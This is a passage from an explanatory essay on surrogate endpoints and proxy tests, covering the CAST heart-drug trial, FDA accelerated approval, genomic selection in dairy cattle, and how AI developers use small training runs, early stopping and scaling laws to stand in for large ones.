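where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients in the two groups who have the event. The constant 8.56 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist.

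The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, an American-led study of heart patients in the late 1980s, was designed to detect a 30% reduction in sudden deaths within three years, from an expected 11% of untreated patients to 7.7%. The formula gives about 1,330 patients per group, or 2,660 in total. The plan was to enroll 4,400, because a real trial needs a margin for problems such as patients who stop taking their pills.

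Suppose the researchers had measured irregular heartbeats instead, and that these fell sharply in 70% of patients on a drug and 30% on a placebo. The formula then gives only 23 patients per group, and a portable heart monitor could provide the results within weeks. The trial's pilot study, which did measure irregular heartbeats, compared four drugs with a placebo in just 500 patients, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the trial's sponsor.

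Such savings can determine whether a trial happens. Prentice (1989) noted in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* that cancer prevention trials had to be so large and expensive that researchers had started only a handful.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These often cause few or no symptoms, but patients who have more of them are about four times as likely to die, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively, so many doctors believed the drugs would also prevent sudden deaths. The FDA had approved both for serious rhythm problems, and more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other in April 1989, according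 to manufacturers' estimates in Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989).

The trial began enrolling patients in June 1987. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and a newer one, moricizine. The investigators kept only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, then randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. The trial therefore tested the drugs on patients whose marker they had already improved.

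The investigators had planned only to test whether the drugs prevented deaths, not to prove harm. An independent monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a warning threshold for harm. In September 1988 the board saw results for two groups, labelled only X and Y, with 3 sudden deaths in one and 19 in the other. Because there were so few deaths, the board chose not to find out which group was taking the drugs.

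By April 1989, when only 15% of the expected events had occurred, the results had crossed the threshold for harm, and the board stopped the use of encainide and flecainide. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The final count, after an average of ten months, was slightly higher and includes eight patients whom doctors resuscitated after a cardiac arrest.

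| Cause of death or cardiac arrest | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The trial of moricizine continued with a new design, in which some patients took a placebo during the first two weeks as well. In those two weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The board stopped this part of the trial in July 1991.

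The pilot study had shown no sign of major harm, but it was too small to rule it out. With about 100 patients in each group, the death rates in the table would mean about eight deaths on a drug and three or four on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using a marker therefore has a second drawback, which is that a trial just large enough to measure the marker may be too small to reveal a dangerous side effect.

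*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) still could not explain the extra deaths. Maloney had pointed out that drugs of this kind can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm. But 11 patients on the drugs also died of shock after another heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo, so the drugs may have harmed the heart in more than one way.

### Prentice's conditions

In the same month that the board stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate endpoint. A marker qualifies only if a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the marker is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. Let x be the treatment, S a patient's marker readings so far, and λ the death rate at a given time. Prentice's conditions are:

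1. The marker predicts the outcome, so the death rate depends on S: λ(S) ≠ λ.
2. The marker captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome: λ(S, x) = λ(S). Patients with the same readings must have the same death rate, whichever treatment they take.
3. The treatment's effects on the marker do not cancel out, as they would if they raised some patients' risk by exactly as much as they lowered others'. Prentice thought this condition would usually hold.

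The heart drugs did not meet the second condition. They suppressed patients' extra beats, but these patients died more often than patients on placebo, whose extra beats had presumably returned.

A marker can fail this condition even if it predicts very well which patients will die. Suppose 10% of patients with a high reading die, but only 4% of those with a low one. A new drug raises the share of patients with low readings from 20% to 80%. If the drug affects survival only through the marker, the overall death rate falls from 8.8% to 5.2%. If it also adds five percentage points to every patient's risk in some other way, the death rate rises to 10.2%. Among patients on the drug, those with low readings still die less often (9% compared with 15%), so comparing these patients with one another would not reveal that the drug causes deaths.

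A drug can also change the marker without changing the outcome. For example, a painkiller may lower a fever but not treat the infection that caused it.

Fidelity is a correlation across candidates, which here are treatments, not patients. To estimate it, researchers need many trials that measured both the marker and survival. They calculate each treatment's effect on both, then correlate the two sets of effects. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) report in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that such studies in cancer have found only a weak to moderate association between effects on common markers and effects on survival or quality of life. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the effect on the marker would account for only a quarter of the variation in the effect on survival.

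Some markers have much better support. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) notes that the FDA accepts lower LDL cholesterol as evidence that a drug prevents heart attacks and strokes. But a marker that works for one kind of treatment may fail for another. Prentice gave the example of blood pressure, which might be a good surrogate for comparing blood-pressure drugs but not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

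Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding markers that met his conditions, and Molenberghs (2002) points out that the conditions are also hard to verify. Researchers can check a marker against survival only after someone has run the long trials that the marker is supposed to replace.

### HIV, Alzheimer's disease and cancer

HIV researchers at first relied heavily on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In the European Concorde trial, published in 1994, people who took the drug zidovudine before they had symptoms kept higher CD4 counts than people who waited. But after three years, 92% of those treated early were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited.

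*Viral load*, the number of copies of the virus's genetic material in a millilitre of blood, proved a much better marker. The virus damages the immune system, so a drug that stops it from multiplying acts on the cause of the disease. From about 1996, combinations of drugs reduced many patients' viral load to undetectable levels, and American deaths from AIDS fell by more than 40% in 1997. Regulators now routinely approve HIV drugs for suppressing viral load, but still require separate evidence on side effects.

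In Alzheimer's disease, the disputed marker is amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in patients' brains. Aducanumab removed amyloid, but two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed mental decline. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because of its effect on amyloid, and three of the agency's outside advisers resigned. Its maker abandoned it in 2024. Another drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, slowed decline in an 18-month trial, but only by about half a point on an 18-point scale. Removing amyloid may therefore help, but a drug can have a large effect on the marker and only a very small effect on patients.

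Tumour shrinkage can be a misleading measure of success, because a tumour can shrink and then grow back, and a treatment can harm patients in other ways. In 2020 the FDA approved Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that had grown despite earlier chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. A later trial with 724 patients compared it with older chemotherapy. Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that half of the patients on Zepzelca alone had died by 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on the older drugs. Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects but did not meet the trial's main goal of longer survival. The FDA withdrew its approval for this use on 30 September 2026, more than six years after granting it.

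The FDA sometimes insists from the start on evidence that a drug extends survival. In November 2026 it rejected ivonescimab, another lung cancer drug, which had not initially extended survival (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*).

### Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials

Zepzelca and aducanumab reached patients through *accelerated approval*, which the FDA introduced in 1992 in response to the HIV epidemic. For a serious disease with few treatments, the agency can approve a drug based on its effect on a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to test whether the drug provides that benefit.

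People with a fatal disease may not live long enough to benefit from a drug that arrives years later. The drug company Merck says accelerated approval made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. Small companies can also earn money earlier, so they can develop treatments they could not otherwise afford to test.

Naci and colleagues estimated what patients gained from early access to cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020. They applied survival results from trials to about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older adults. Early access gave these patients about 76,000 extra years of life, or five months each on average. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain.

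This resembles the earlier case in which a few candidates are worth far more than all the others. It may be reasonable to approve some useless drugs to get the few excellent ones to patients sooner. But the approvals were expensive, adding $20.1 billion to Medicare spending. More than half of the patients received drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew.

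The case for early approval also depends on confirmatory trials finding the failures quickly. The table combines figures from *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* and *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. The first is an analysis by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme. Both count each approved use of a drug separately.

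| Accelerated approvals | Total | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, 1992–2024 | 344 | 189 | 45 | 110 |
| Cancer, 1992–2022 | 167 | 102 | 31 | 34 |

A cancer drug can receive full approval without being shown to lengthen life. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study of 46 accelerated approvals with at least five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63% to full approval, but only 43% of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit. RAPS (2024) reports that the drug had improved survival in 14 of the 29 conversions. Many confirmatory trials also measure a surrogate, such as the time until a cancer grows, which leaves the effect on survival uncertain.

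Confirmatory trials are often late. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of 104 unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, they have less reason to join a trial that might give them something else. Marqibo, a leukaemia drug, kept its accelerated approval for almost ten years before the FDA withdrew it, according to the agency's list *Withdrawn*. Drugs with large benefits tend to complete the process soonest, so *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* recommends treating a long delay as a warning sign.

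In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and to withdraw failed drugs faster. According to FDA data in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, drugs reach full approval nearly two years sooner when the trial has already started. Some of that difference comes from the trial's earlier start.

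These rules do not cover every drug that the FDA approves based on a marker. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* that most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. Regular approval does not automatically require a company to run another trial to find out whether patients live longer.

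## Dairy cattle: DNA tests in place of waiting for daughters

Dairy breeders also replaced a slow test with a quick marker, but they kept collecting results from the slow test. Bulls give no milk, so for decades breeders judged them by their daughters' yields, a method called progeny testing. Artificial insemination made this practical because one bull could father calves on hundreds of farms.

A draft of *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Schaeffer, 2006) describes how breeding companies tested Canadian Holstein bulls. Each year, the companies mated about 1,000 outstanding cows to chosen bulls and bought about 500 of the male calves. When a calf was a year old, the company used his semen for 500 to 800 matings, enough to get milk records from about 100 daughters. It then had to wait for the daughters to be born, grow up, calve and complete about ten months of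 milking. The result came 64 months after the young bull's conception, and only about 20 of the 500 bulls passed. Testing cost about C$50,000 per bull, including housing, semen collection and payments to farmers, or about C$1.25 million for each bull that passed. In the United States, companies tested 1,200 Holstein bulls a year for about $30 million, according to the agriculture department's Agricultural Research Service.

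### Predicting a calf's value from its DNA

*Genomic selection* uses a prediction from a calf's DNA instead of waiting for daughters. A laboratory chip reads the DNA at tens of thousands of markers, which are places where cattle commonly differ by a single chemical letter. Most markers don't affect milk themselves, but calves inherit DNA in long stretches, so a marker is usually inherited with the genes beside it and can indicate which versions of those genes a calf has.

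Wiggans, Cole and colleagues (2017), in *Genomic Selection in Dairy Cattle*, explain how American geneticists make the prediction:

1. They assemble a reference population of animals with both DNA readings and performance records. A cow has her own records, and a bull has his daughters'.
2. At each marker, an animal has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given letter. A statistical model estimates how much each extra copy raises or lowers a trait, for all the markers at once.
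3. For a new calf, they multiply the number of copies at each marker by the estimated effect and add up the results.

If x is the number of copies and b the effect of each, then

predicted value = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Suppose there were only three markers, with effects on yearly milk yield of +20, −10 and +5 kilograms per copy. A calf with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would have a predicted value of 30 kilograms. Real predictions also use the pedigree. The first chip had 54,001 markers, and geneticists first tested the method on just over 5,000 bulls. With more markers than animals, many different sets of effects would fit the data equally well, so the model assumes that most effects are small.

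Breeders could already predict a bull's genetic value for free by averaging his parents' values. But this gives full brothers the same score, even though each inherits a different half of each parent's genes. The DNA test detects these differences, so it can give the brothers different scores.

### Why a less accurate test can give faster gains

Breeders predict the annual gain in a trait with a version of the general formula for the rate of improvement:

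annual gain = i · r · σ / L

Here i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the selected animals' average score exceeds the mean. It is 2.06 if breeders keep the top 5%. The accuracy r is the test's fidelity, σ is again the spread of the true values, and L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born.

Breeders select bulls and cows differently, and select the parents of future bulls more strictly than the parents of ordinary cows. They therefore add up i · r over four groups of parents and divide by the sum of the four intervals. The table uses Schaeffer's figures, except that three of the DNA intervals are about 1.75 years instead of the one year in his draft, because an animal that mates at one year old is about 1.75 years old when the calf is born.

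| Parents | i | r, daughter test | L, daughter test | r, DNA test | L, DNA test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 2.06 | 0.99 | 10 years | 0.75 | 1.75 years |
| Fathers of cows | 1.40 | 0.75 | 6 years | 0.75 | 1.75 years |
| Mothers of bulls | 2.42 | 0.60 | 5 years | 0.75 | 1.75 years |
| Mothers of cows | 0.27 | 0.50 | 3 years | 0.50 | 3 years |

For fathers of bulls alone, accuracy falls by about a quarter, but the annual gain rises from 0.20σ (2.06 × 0.99 / 10) to 0.88σ (2.06 × 0.75 / 1.75). Across all four groups, the sum of i · r falls only slightly, from 4.68 to 4.55, because the DNA test is more accurate than the old scheme for mothers of bulls. The sum of the intervals falls from 24 years to 8.25, so the annual gain rises 2.8 times, from 0.195σ to 0.55σ. On these assumptions, the DNA scheme would still match the old one if its accuracy dropped to 0.25.

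With one-year intervals, the draft forecast nearly four times the old rate of gain and a 97% cost saving. Schaeffer's published paper (2006) gave lower forecasts: genetic change would double and the cost of proving bulls would fall by 92%. Most of the draft's saving came from no longer keeping and testing 500 bulls. Reading the DNA of 1,000 cows and 500 calves, then buying the best 20 calves, would cost C$850,000 a year instead of C$25 million.

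These comparisons left out the cost of training the model, most of which breeders had already paid through decades of milk recording and progeny tests. Cole (2025) notes in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* that breeders had also stored frozen semen from the tested bulls, so laboratories could read the DNA of bulls whose daughters' yields were already known.

### Results in Holsteins

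Official DNA-based evaluations of American Holsteins began in January 2009. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, used the national database to track the next several years. The average age of bulls' fathers when their sons were born fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5, and the average age of bulls' mothers fell from about 4 years to nearly 2.5.

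| Trait | Change in annual genetic gain |
|---|---|
| Milk, fat and protein yield | up by about 50–100% |
| Fertility, length of productive life and udder health | up threefold to fourfold |

The second group of traits had been improving very slowly or not at all. Genes account for little of the variation in these traits, so breeders can learn little about a cow's genetic value from her own record. They also learn how long she will last only late in her life. Pooling the records of thousands of animals to estimate each marker's effect helps most with such traits.

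Canadian Holsteins also improved faster. Canadian Dairy Network's *Genetic Gain Before and After Genomics* (2017) compares the five years to 2009 with the five years to 2016. Total genetic gain rose from 355 to 603 kilograms for milk, from 14.0 to 29.8 kilograms for fat, and from 11.8 to 24.0 kilograms for protein.

Shorter generations were only part of the reason. *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for American Holsteins on Net Merit, an index that combines many traits according to their effect on a cow's lifetime profit. The parents' lead in the table is how far their Net Merit exceeded the average for animals their age.

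| Parents | Interval, 2001–2005 | Interval, 2011–2016 | Lead, 2001–2005 | Lead, 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 6.8 years | 3.1 years | $242 | $521 |
| Fathers of cows | 6.7 years | 5.3 years | $183 | $387 |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.2 years | 3.0 years | $123 | $350 |
| Mothers of cows | 3.9 years | 3.5 years | $28 | $32 |
| Sum | 21.6 years | 14.9 years | $576 | $1,290 |

Dividing the summed leads by the summed intervals gives an annual gain of about $27 in the first period and $87 in the second. If only the intervals had changed, the second figure would have been $39, so choosing better parents contributed more than shortening the intervals. Cheap tests make that choice easier because breeders can compare many more calves and young cows. Wiggans and colleagues mainly credit the shorter intervals, but they were looking at the parents of bulls on the market, and the ages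 of those parents fell furthest.

Some of the acceleration may have had other causes. The average Net Merit of newly marketed bulls was already rising faster before DNA tests, by $48 a year in the late 2000s compared with $19 a year earlier in the decade. After the tests arrived, it rose by $85 a year.

Generation intervals cannot fall much further, because a bull calf has to mature before he can breed and a faster DNA test would not change that. Hoard's Dairyman's *Generation intervals in the age of genomics* reports that fathers only 1.5 years old are becoming common, which means collecting semen from bulls at about nine months. Bulls that young produce less semen, and its quality is lower, so companies need more bulls. Cole expects no further reduction without advanced laboratory methods of reproduction.

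### Checking predictions against real daughters

Many daughters of young bulls chosen for their DNA are on farms that record milk production, so breeders learn within a few years how good their predictions were. Drug companies using poor disease models seldom find out that quickly. Wiggans and colleagues compared August 2011 predictions for young bulls with their daughters' performance up to December 2014. The table gives the correlations, calculated from the share of variation that each prediction explained.

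| Trait | Parents' average | DNA-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Protein yield | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Fat content of milk | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Length of productive life | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Daughters' fertility | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Stillbirths among the bull's calves | 0.36 | 0.42 |

These figures somewhat understate the test's accuracy, because the daughters' records contain random error and breeders had already selected the bulls, which left less variation to predict. But the figures show clearly where the test was strong and where it was weak. The test also somewhat exaggerated the differences between bulls. If one bull had a predicted advantage of 10 kilograms of fat over another, the real difference was about 8.7 kilograms on average.

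Geneticists also use the same records to retrain the model, adding newly recorded animals to the reference population and estimating the marker effects again. By April 2016, about 263,000 American Holsteins in the system had both DNA readings and performance data. Measuring actual performance adds little cost because farmers milk their cows anyway and many already pay for monthly recording visits. A bull may have many sons and daughters before his first daughters' records arrive, so those records often come too late to prevent a bad choice, but they improve later choices.

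Better rankings of bulls have not clearly made milk production per cow grow faster. Hutchins and Funes-Leal (2025), in *After a Decade of Genomic Testing, Are Milk Yields Being Impacted?*, found that the predicted milk yield of bulls on the American market grew by 2.53% a year before 2010 and 4.26% a year afterwards. The average cow's actual yield grew by 1.3% a year in both periods.

Geneticists estimate bulls' breeding values from herds in a recording programme, which covered only about 44% of American cows in 2022 and tends to include the more productive farms. Some bulls' daughters may do well in those herds but not elsewhere. Yields began to grow faster in states with smaller herds than in states with large ones from 2013, about when the first daughters of DNA-tested bulls would have started producing milk. Total yield is also an incomplete measure of what breeders were trying to improve,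 because most farmers are paid for fat and protein instead of the weight of milk. Hutchins and Funes-Leal doubt that hotter weather cancelled the gains, because the heat would have had to worsen abruptly around 2010.

By contrast, Cole attributes 67% of the growth in Holsteins' protein yield since 2009 to genetics, compared with an average of 60% over 55 years. Both findings can be true if improvements in feeding and management slowed. The comparisons with daughters are good evidence that the DNA test ranks bulls well in recorded herds, but they cannot show how much the average farm benefits.

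### Inbreeding

Breeders everywhere want sons and daughters of the same few top-scoring animals, so more calves have closely related parents. Such a calf can inherit the same stretch of DNA from both parents, and with it two copies of a harmful gene. Inbred cows also tend to be less fertile and less productive, and inbreeding reduces the genetic variety available for later selection. Inbreeding builds up faster when generations are shorter. If each generation adds one percentage point, cutting the interval from six years to three doubles the annual increase.

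Average inbreeding measured from DNA rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016 among North American Holsteins, according to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*. For comparison, the calf of two half-siblings has an expected inbreeding of 12.5% if their other ancestors are unrelated. American evaluators report in *What Role Does Inbreeding Play in Genetic Base Changes?* (Cole, 2025) that young animals have rapidly become more closely related over the past five years.

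Genetic gains can speed up without faster inbreeding. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues studied three French breeds in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (2019). Annual gains rose by 33% in Holsteins and 50% in Montbéliardes, but the rate of inbreeding rose sharply only in Holsteins. Breeders can also use DNA readings to avoid mating close relatives. The readings also reveal some lethal genes. If a stretch of DNA is common in single copies but never appears in two, having two copies probably kills the embryo.

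### Traits left out and records that stop

A test can help breeders improve only the traits they measure and select for. Between 1964 and 2004, before DNA tests, American Holsteins' annual milk yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, but by 2004 cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes a University of Minnesota herd that scientists had kept without selection since 1964. Its yield and fertility stayed the same, while a selected herd under the same conditions followed the national trend, so selection for milk probably caused the decline in fertility.

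According to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, Holstein fertility stopped falling around 2000 and is now improving along with milk yield. The Net Merit index includes fertility, and breeders have reduced its emphasis on yield over the years. But later American data summarised by Milk SA, a South African dairy organisation, showed Jersey fertility still declining. Faster selection would also speed up any damage to a trait that nobody records. Wiggans and colleagues list heat resistance and feed efficiency among the traits still to be added to DNA evaluations.

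Predictions also become less accurate without new records. Over generations, the shuffling of DNA separates markers from the genes beside them, and new calves are less closely related to the animals whose records trained the model. *Stochastic simulations to optimize genomic selection for laying hens* reports that cutting the generation interval from 60 weeks to 30 lowered accuracy, because the model relied more on records from earlier generations and fewer birds of the same generation had records. Testing the DNA of females as well as males made up for part of the loss.

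Schaeffer proposed spending the money saved on progeny tests on a group of herds with about 10,000 cows, where breeders would record more traits and re-estimate the marker effects every year or two. But DNA predictions made milk recording seem less valuable to farmers, and Wiggans and colleagues warned in 2017 that less recording could make future predictions less accurate. By 2025 the American database held more than 10 million DNA readings, over nine million of them from females. Cole considers continued recording essential and reports that national databases of performance records are still growing in most countries with intensive dairy farming.

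## Small AI training runs as stand-ins for large ones

Dairy breeders can check their DNA tests against the milk that thousands of daughters later produce. AI developers can seldom check their small training runs this way, because they train the large model once, with one method, and never learn how the alternatives would have turned out.

A language model is a program that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its predictions depend on its *parameters*, which are numbers that the training program adjusts slightly after each batch of text. Developers call this main stage of training *pretraining*. Researchers usually estimate the compute it needs as

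C = 6 · N · D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text needs 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Making both the model and the text ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute. As König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out, a leading model now needs tens of thousands of chips, so its developers have to make design decisions at a size where they can afford only one run.

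These decisions include which text to use, how to arrange the network and how to set its *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Testing 64 ideas at full size would take 64 times the compute needed to train the final model. To use less compute, developers can stop weak candidates early, or test them on much smaller models and extrapolate.

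### Stopping weak candidates early

*Successive halving* gives every candidate a little training and then spends more only on the better ones. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to choosing hyperparameters. If there are 64 candidates and a full run lasts 64 units of training, it can work like this:

1. Train all 64 candidates for one unit.
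2. Measure each candidate's *loss*, a score for its errors, on data kept out of training. Discard the half with the highest losses.
3. Resume the others until each has had twice as much training, then discard half again. Repeat until only one candidate is left, and finish training it.

| Round | Candidates | Total training each | Units spent in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
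| 3 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 1 | 64 | 32 |

The search uses 256 units of training, as much as four full runs. Training all 64 candidates fully would take 4,096 units, 16 times as much. In their own experiments, Jamieson and Talwalkar typically reached about the same accuracy ten times faster than with standard methods.

Early results show which of two candidates will finish ahead once each one's loss is close enough to its final value. Suppose the candidates would finish with losses of 2.0 and 2.2. Once each loss is less than 0.1 from its final value, the better candidate must already be ahead. Candidates with similar final losses need more training before anyone can tell them apart. But researchers don't know in advance how quickly losses will approach their final values, so they can't rule out that a candidate that is behind will overtake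 the others later.

Successive halving can fail when the candidate that would finish best starts out behind. Suppose that after t units of training, candidate A has a loss of 2.5 + 1/t and candidate B has a loss of 2.3 + 1.5/t. After one unit, A is ahead, with a loss of 3.50 against 3.80 for B. B overtakes A during the third unit, and after 64 units its loss is 2.32, compared with 2.52 for A. If most of the other candidates resemble A and the first round lasts one unit, successive halving discards B in that round.

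A search could instead start with fewer candidates and train each for longer before the first cut, but it might then miss a good candidate by never trying it. Hyperband, a method from Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), divides the budget among several searches, from ones that make the first cut early to ones that make it late. The table shows their example, in which a full run lasts 81 units and each cut keeps a third of the candidates. The compute figures assume that every round restarts training from the beginning.

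| Candidates at the start | Units of training before the first cut | Candidates in later rounds | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 27, 9, 3, 1 | 5 |
| 27 | 3 | 9, 3, 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3, 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 81 | none | 5 |

Hyperband tries 128 candidates with the compute of 21 full runs. The hastiest search alone would use the compute of only five, so guarding against early cuts roughly quadruples the total. Even then, only the five candidates in the last row are safe from an early cut.

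In one test on a small network that reads handwritten digits, the search that dropped candidates second-soonest did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to know in advance which search to use. On three larger image tasks, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as fully training randomly chosen candidates. On two of those tasks, however, repeating the search that dropped candidates soonest beat everything else, so Hyperband's more cautious searches were unnecessary there.

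For the largest language models, even the first round of successive halving takes too much compute, because giving 64 candidates a sixty-fourth of a full run each uses as much as training the final model. Developers therefore shrink the model as well as shortening the run.

### Extrapolating the loss

A language model's loss measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that came next. If the model gave the correct token probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a long text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of about 3.0.

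In 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind found that this loss falls in a regular way as the model and its training text grow. Such a regularity is called a *scaling law*. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a simple version:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

Here C is the training compute, and A, α and E are constants that researchers fit to the results of small runs. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

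Suppose E is 1.9, and two small runs with 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ operations have losses of 4.64 and 4.11. To forecast the loss at 10²⁰ operations:

1. Subtract E from both losses, which leaves 2.74 and 2.21.
2. Divide 2.21 by 2.74 to get 0.807. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of the reducible loss. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.093, because 10^−0.093 is 0.807.
3. The larger run has 1,000 times the compute of the second small run, so multiply 2.21 by 0.807 three times. The result is 1.16.
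4. Add E back to get a forecast of 3.06.

The values of E and α come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers have found exponents as high as 0.154 when they used different text and divided it into tokens differently, so a developer has to fit the law to its own training method.

Small errors grow when researchers extrapolate this far. If random variation had raised the second loss from 4.11 to 4.13, the forecast would have been 3.10 instead of 3.06. Lowering the loss by 0.04 at this size would take nearly 50% more compute. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough to plan a large run but too rough to choose between two similar training methods.

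Forecasts of a large model's loss from small runs have a good record. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. König and colleagues cite another team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of its compute. They also note that several groups found their scaling laws held only while the mix of training text stayed the same. A developer comparing different mixes therefore can't assume one law covers them all.

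### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. Each unit in a layer multiplies its n inputs by n parameters and adds up the results. With the usual training algorithms, one step changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the sum changes by about n times the learning rate. In a layer 16 times as wide, the same learning rate has about 16 times the effect, which can make training unstable.

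The remedy is to divide the learning rate by the increase in width. If 0.004 works best in a layer with 256 inputs, a layer with 4,096 inputs should use 0.00025. A set of rules called μP applies this reasoning to each part of the network, so that developers can tune a small model and convert its settings for a large one. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the original demonstration, in which researchers carried settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

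These rules do not automatically cover batch size (the amount of text the model processes in each step) or the length of training. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends them to deeper networks and larger batches, but reports that the best settings for a short run need adjustment for a long one. *Complete-muE* (2026) gives one such adjustment for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The learning rate should double if the batch becomes four times as large and halve if training becomes four times as long.

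The developers of a video model used a similar procedure. *Summer-22B* (2026) reports that learning rates tuned at 30 million parameters needed little change at 1 billion, and that those tuned over 1,000 steps still worked over 100,000 after a correction for the length of the run. Small runs are reliable here partly because researchers understand why the best setting changes with size. NACA's engineers likewise got useful results from small wings because they knew which ratio to keep the same.

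### How often small models pick the right data

No comparable theory tells developers which text to train on, so they have to compare datasets by experiment. Magnusson and colleagues measured how well experiments on small models predict which datasets are best for larger ones. They prepared 25 datasets with different sources and filters, and used each to train models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each combination three times with different random numbers, which made 1,050 models, although they stopped many of the repeat runs early. The project used about 820,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Because they trained the largest models on all 25 datasets, they could check how large models performed on the datasets that a small test would have rejected.

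For each pair of datasets, they asked whether the one that looked better with a small model also gave the better large model, judged by the average score on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Models with 150 million parameters picked the right dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If p is the share of correct pairs and both sets of scores are normally distributed, the fidelity is

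ρ = sin(π(p − 0.5))

so 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. Testing all 25 datasets at this size takes roughly half the compute of one large run. By the formula for a single round, it gives an expected gain of 1.59σ, where σ is the spread of the datasets' true values. Training 25 large models would give 1.97σ but cost about 50 times as much.

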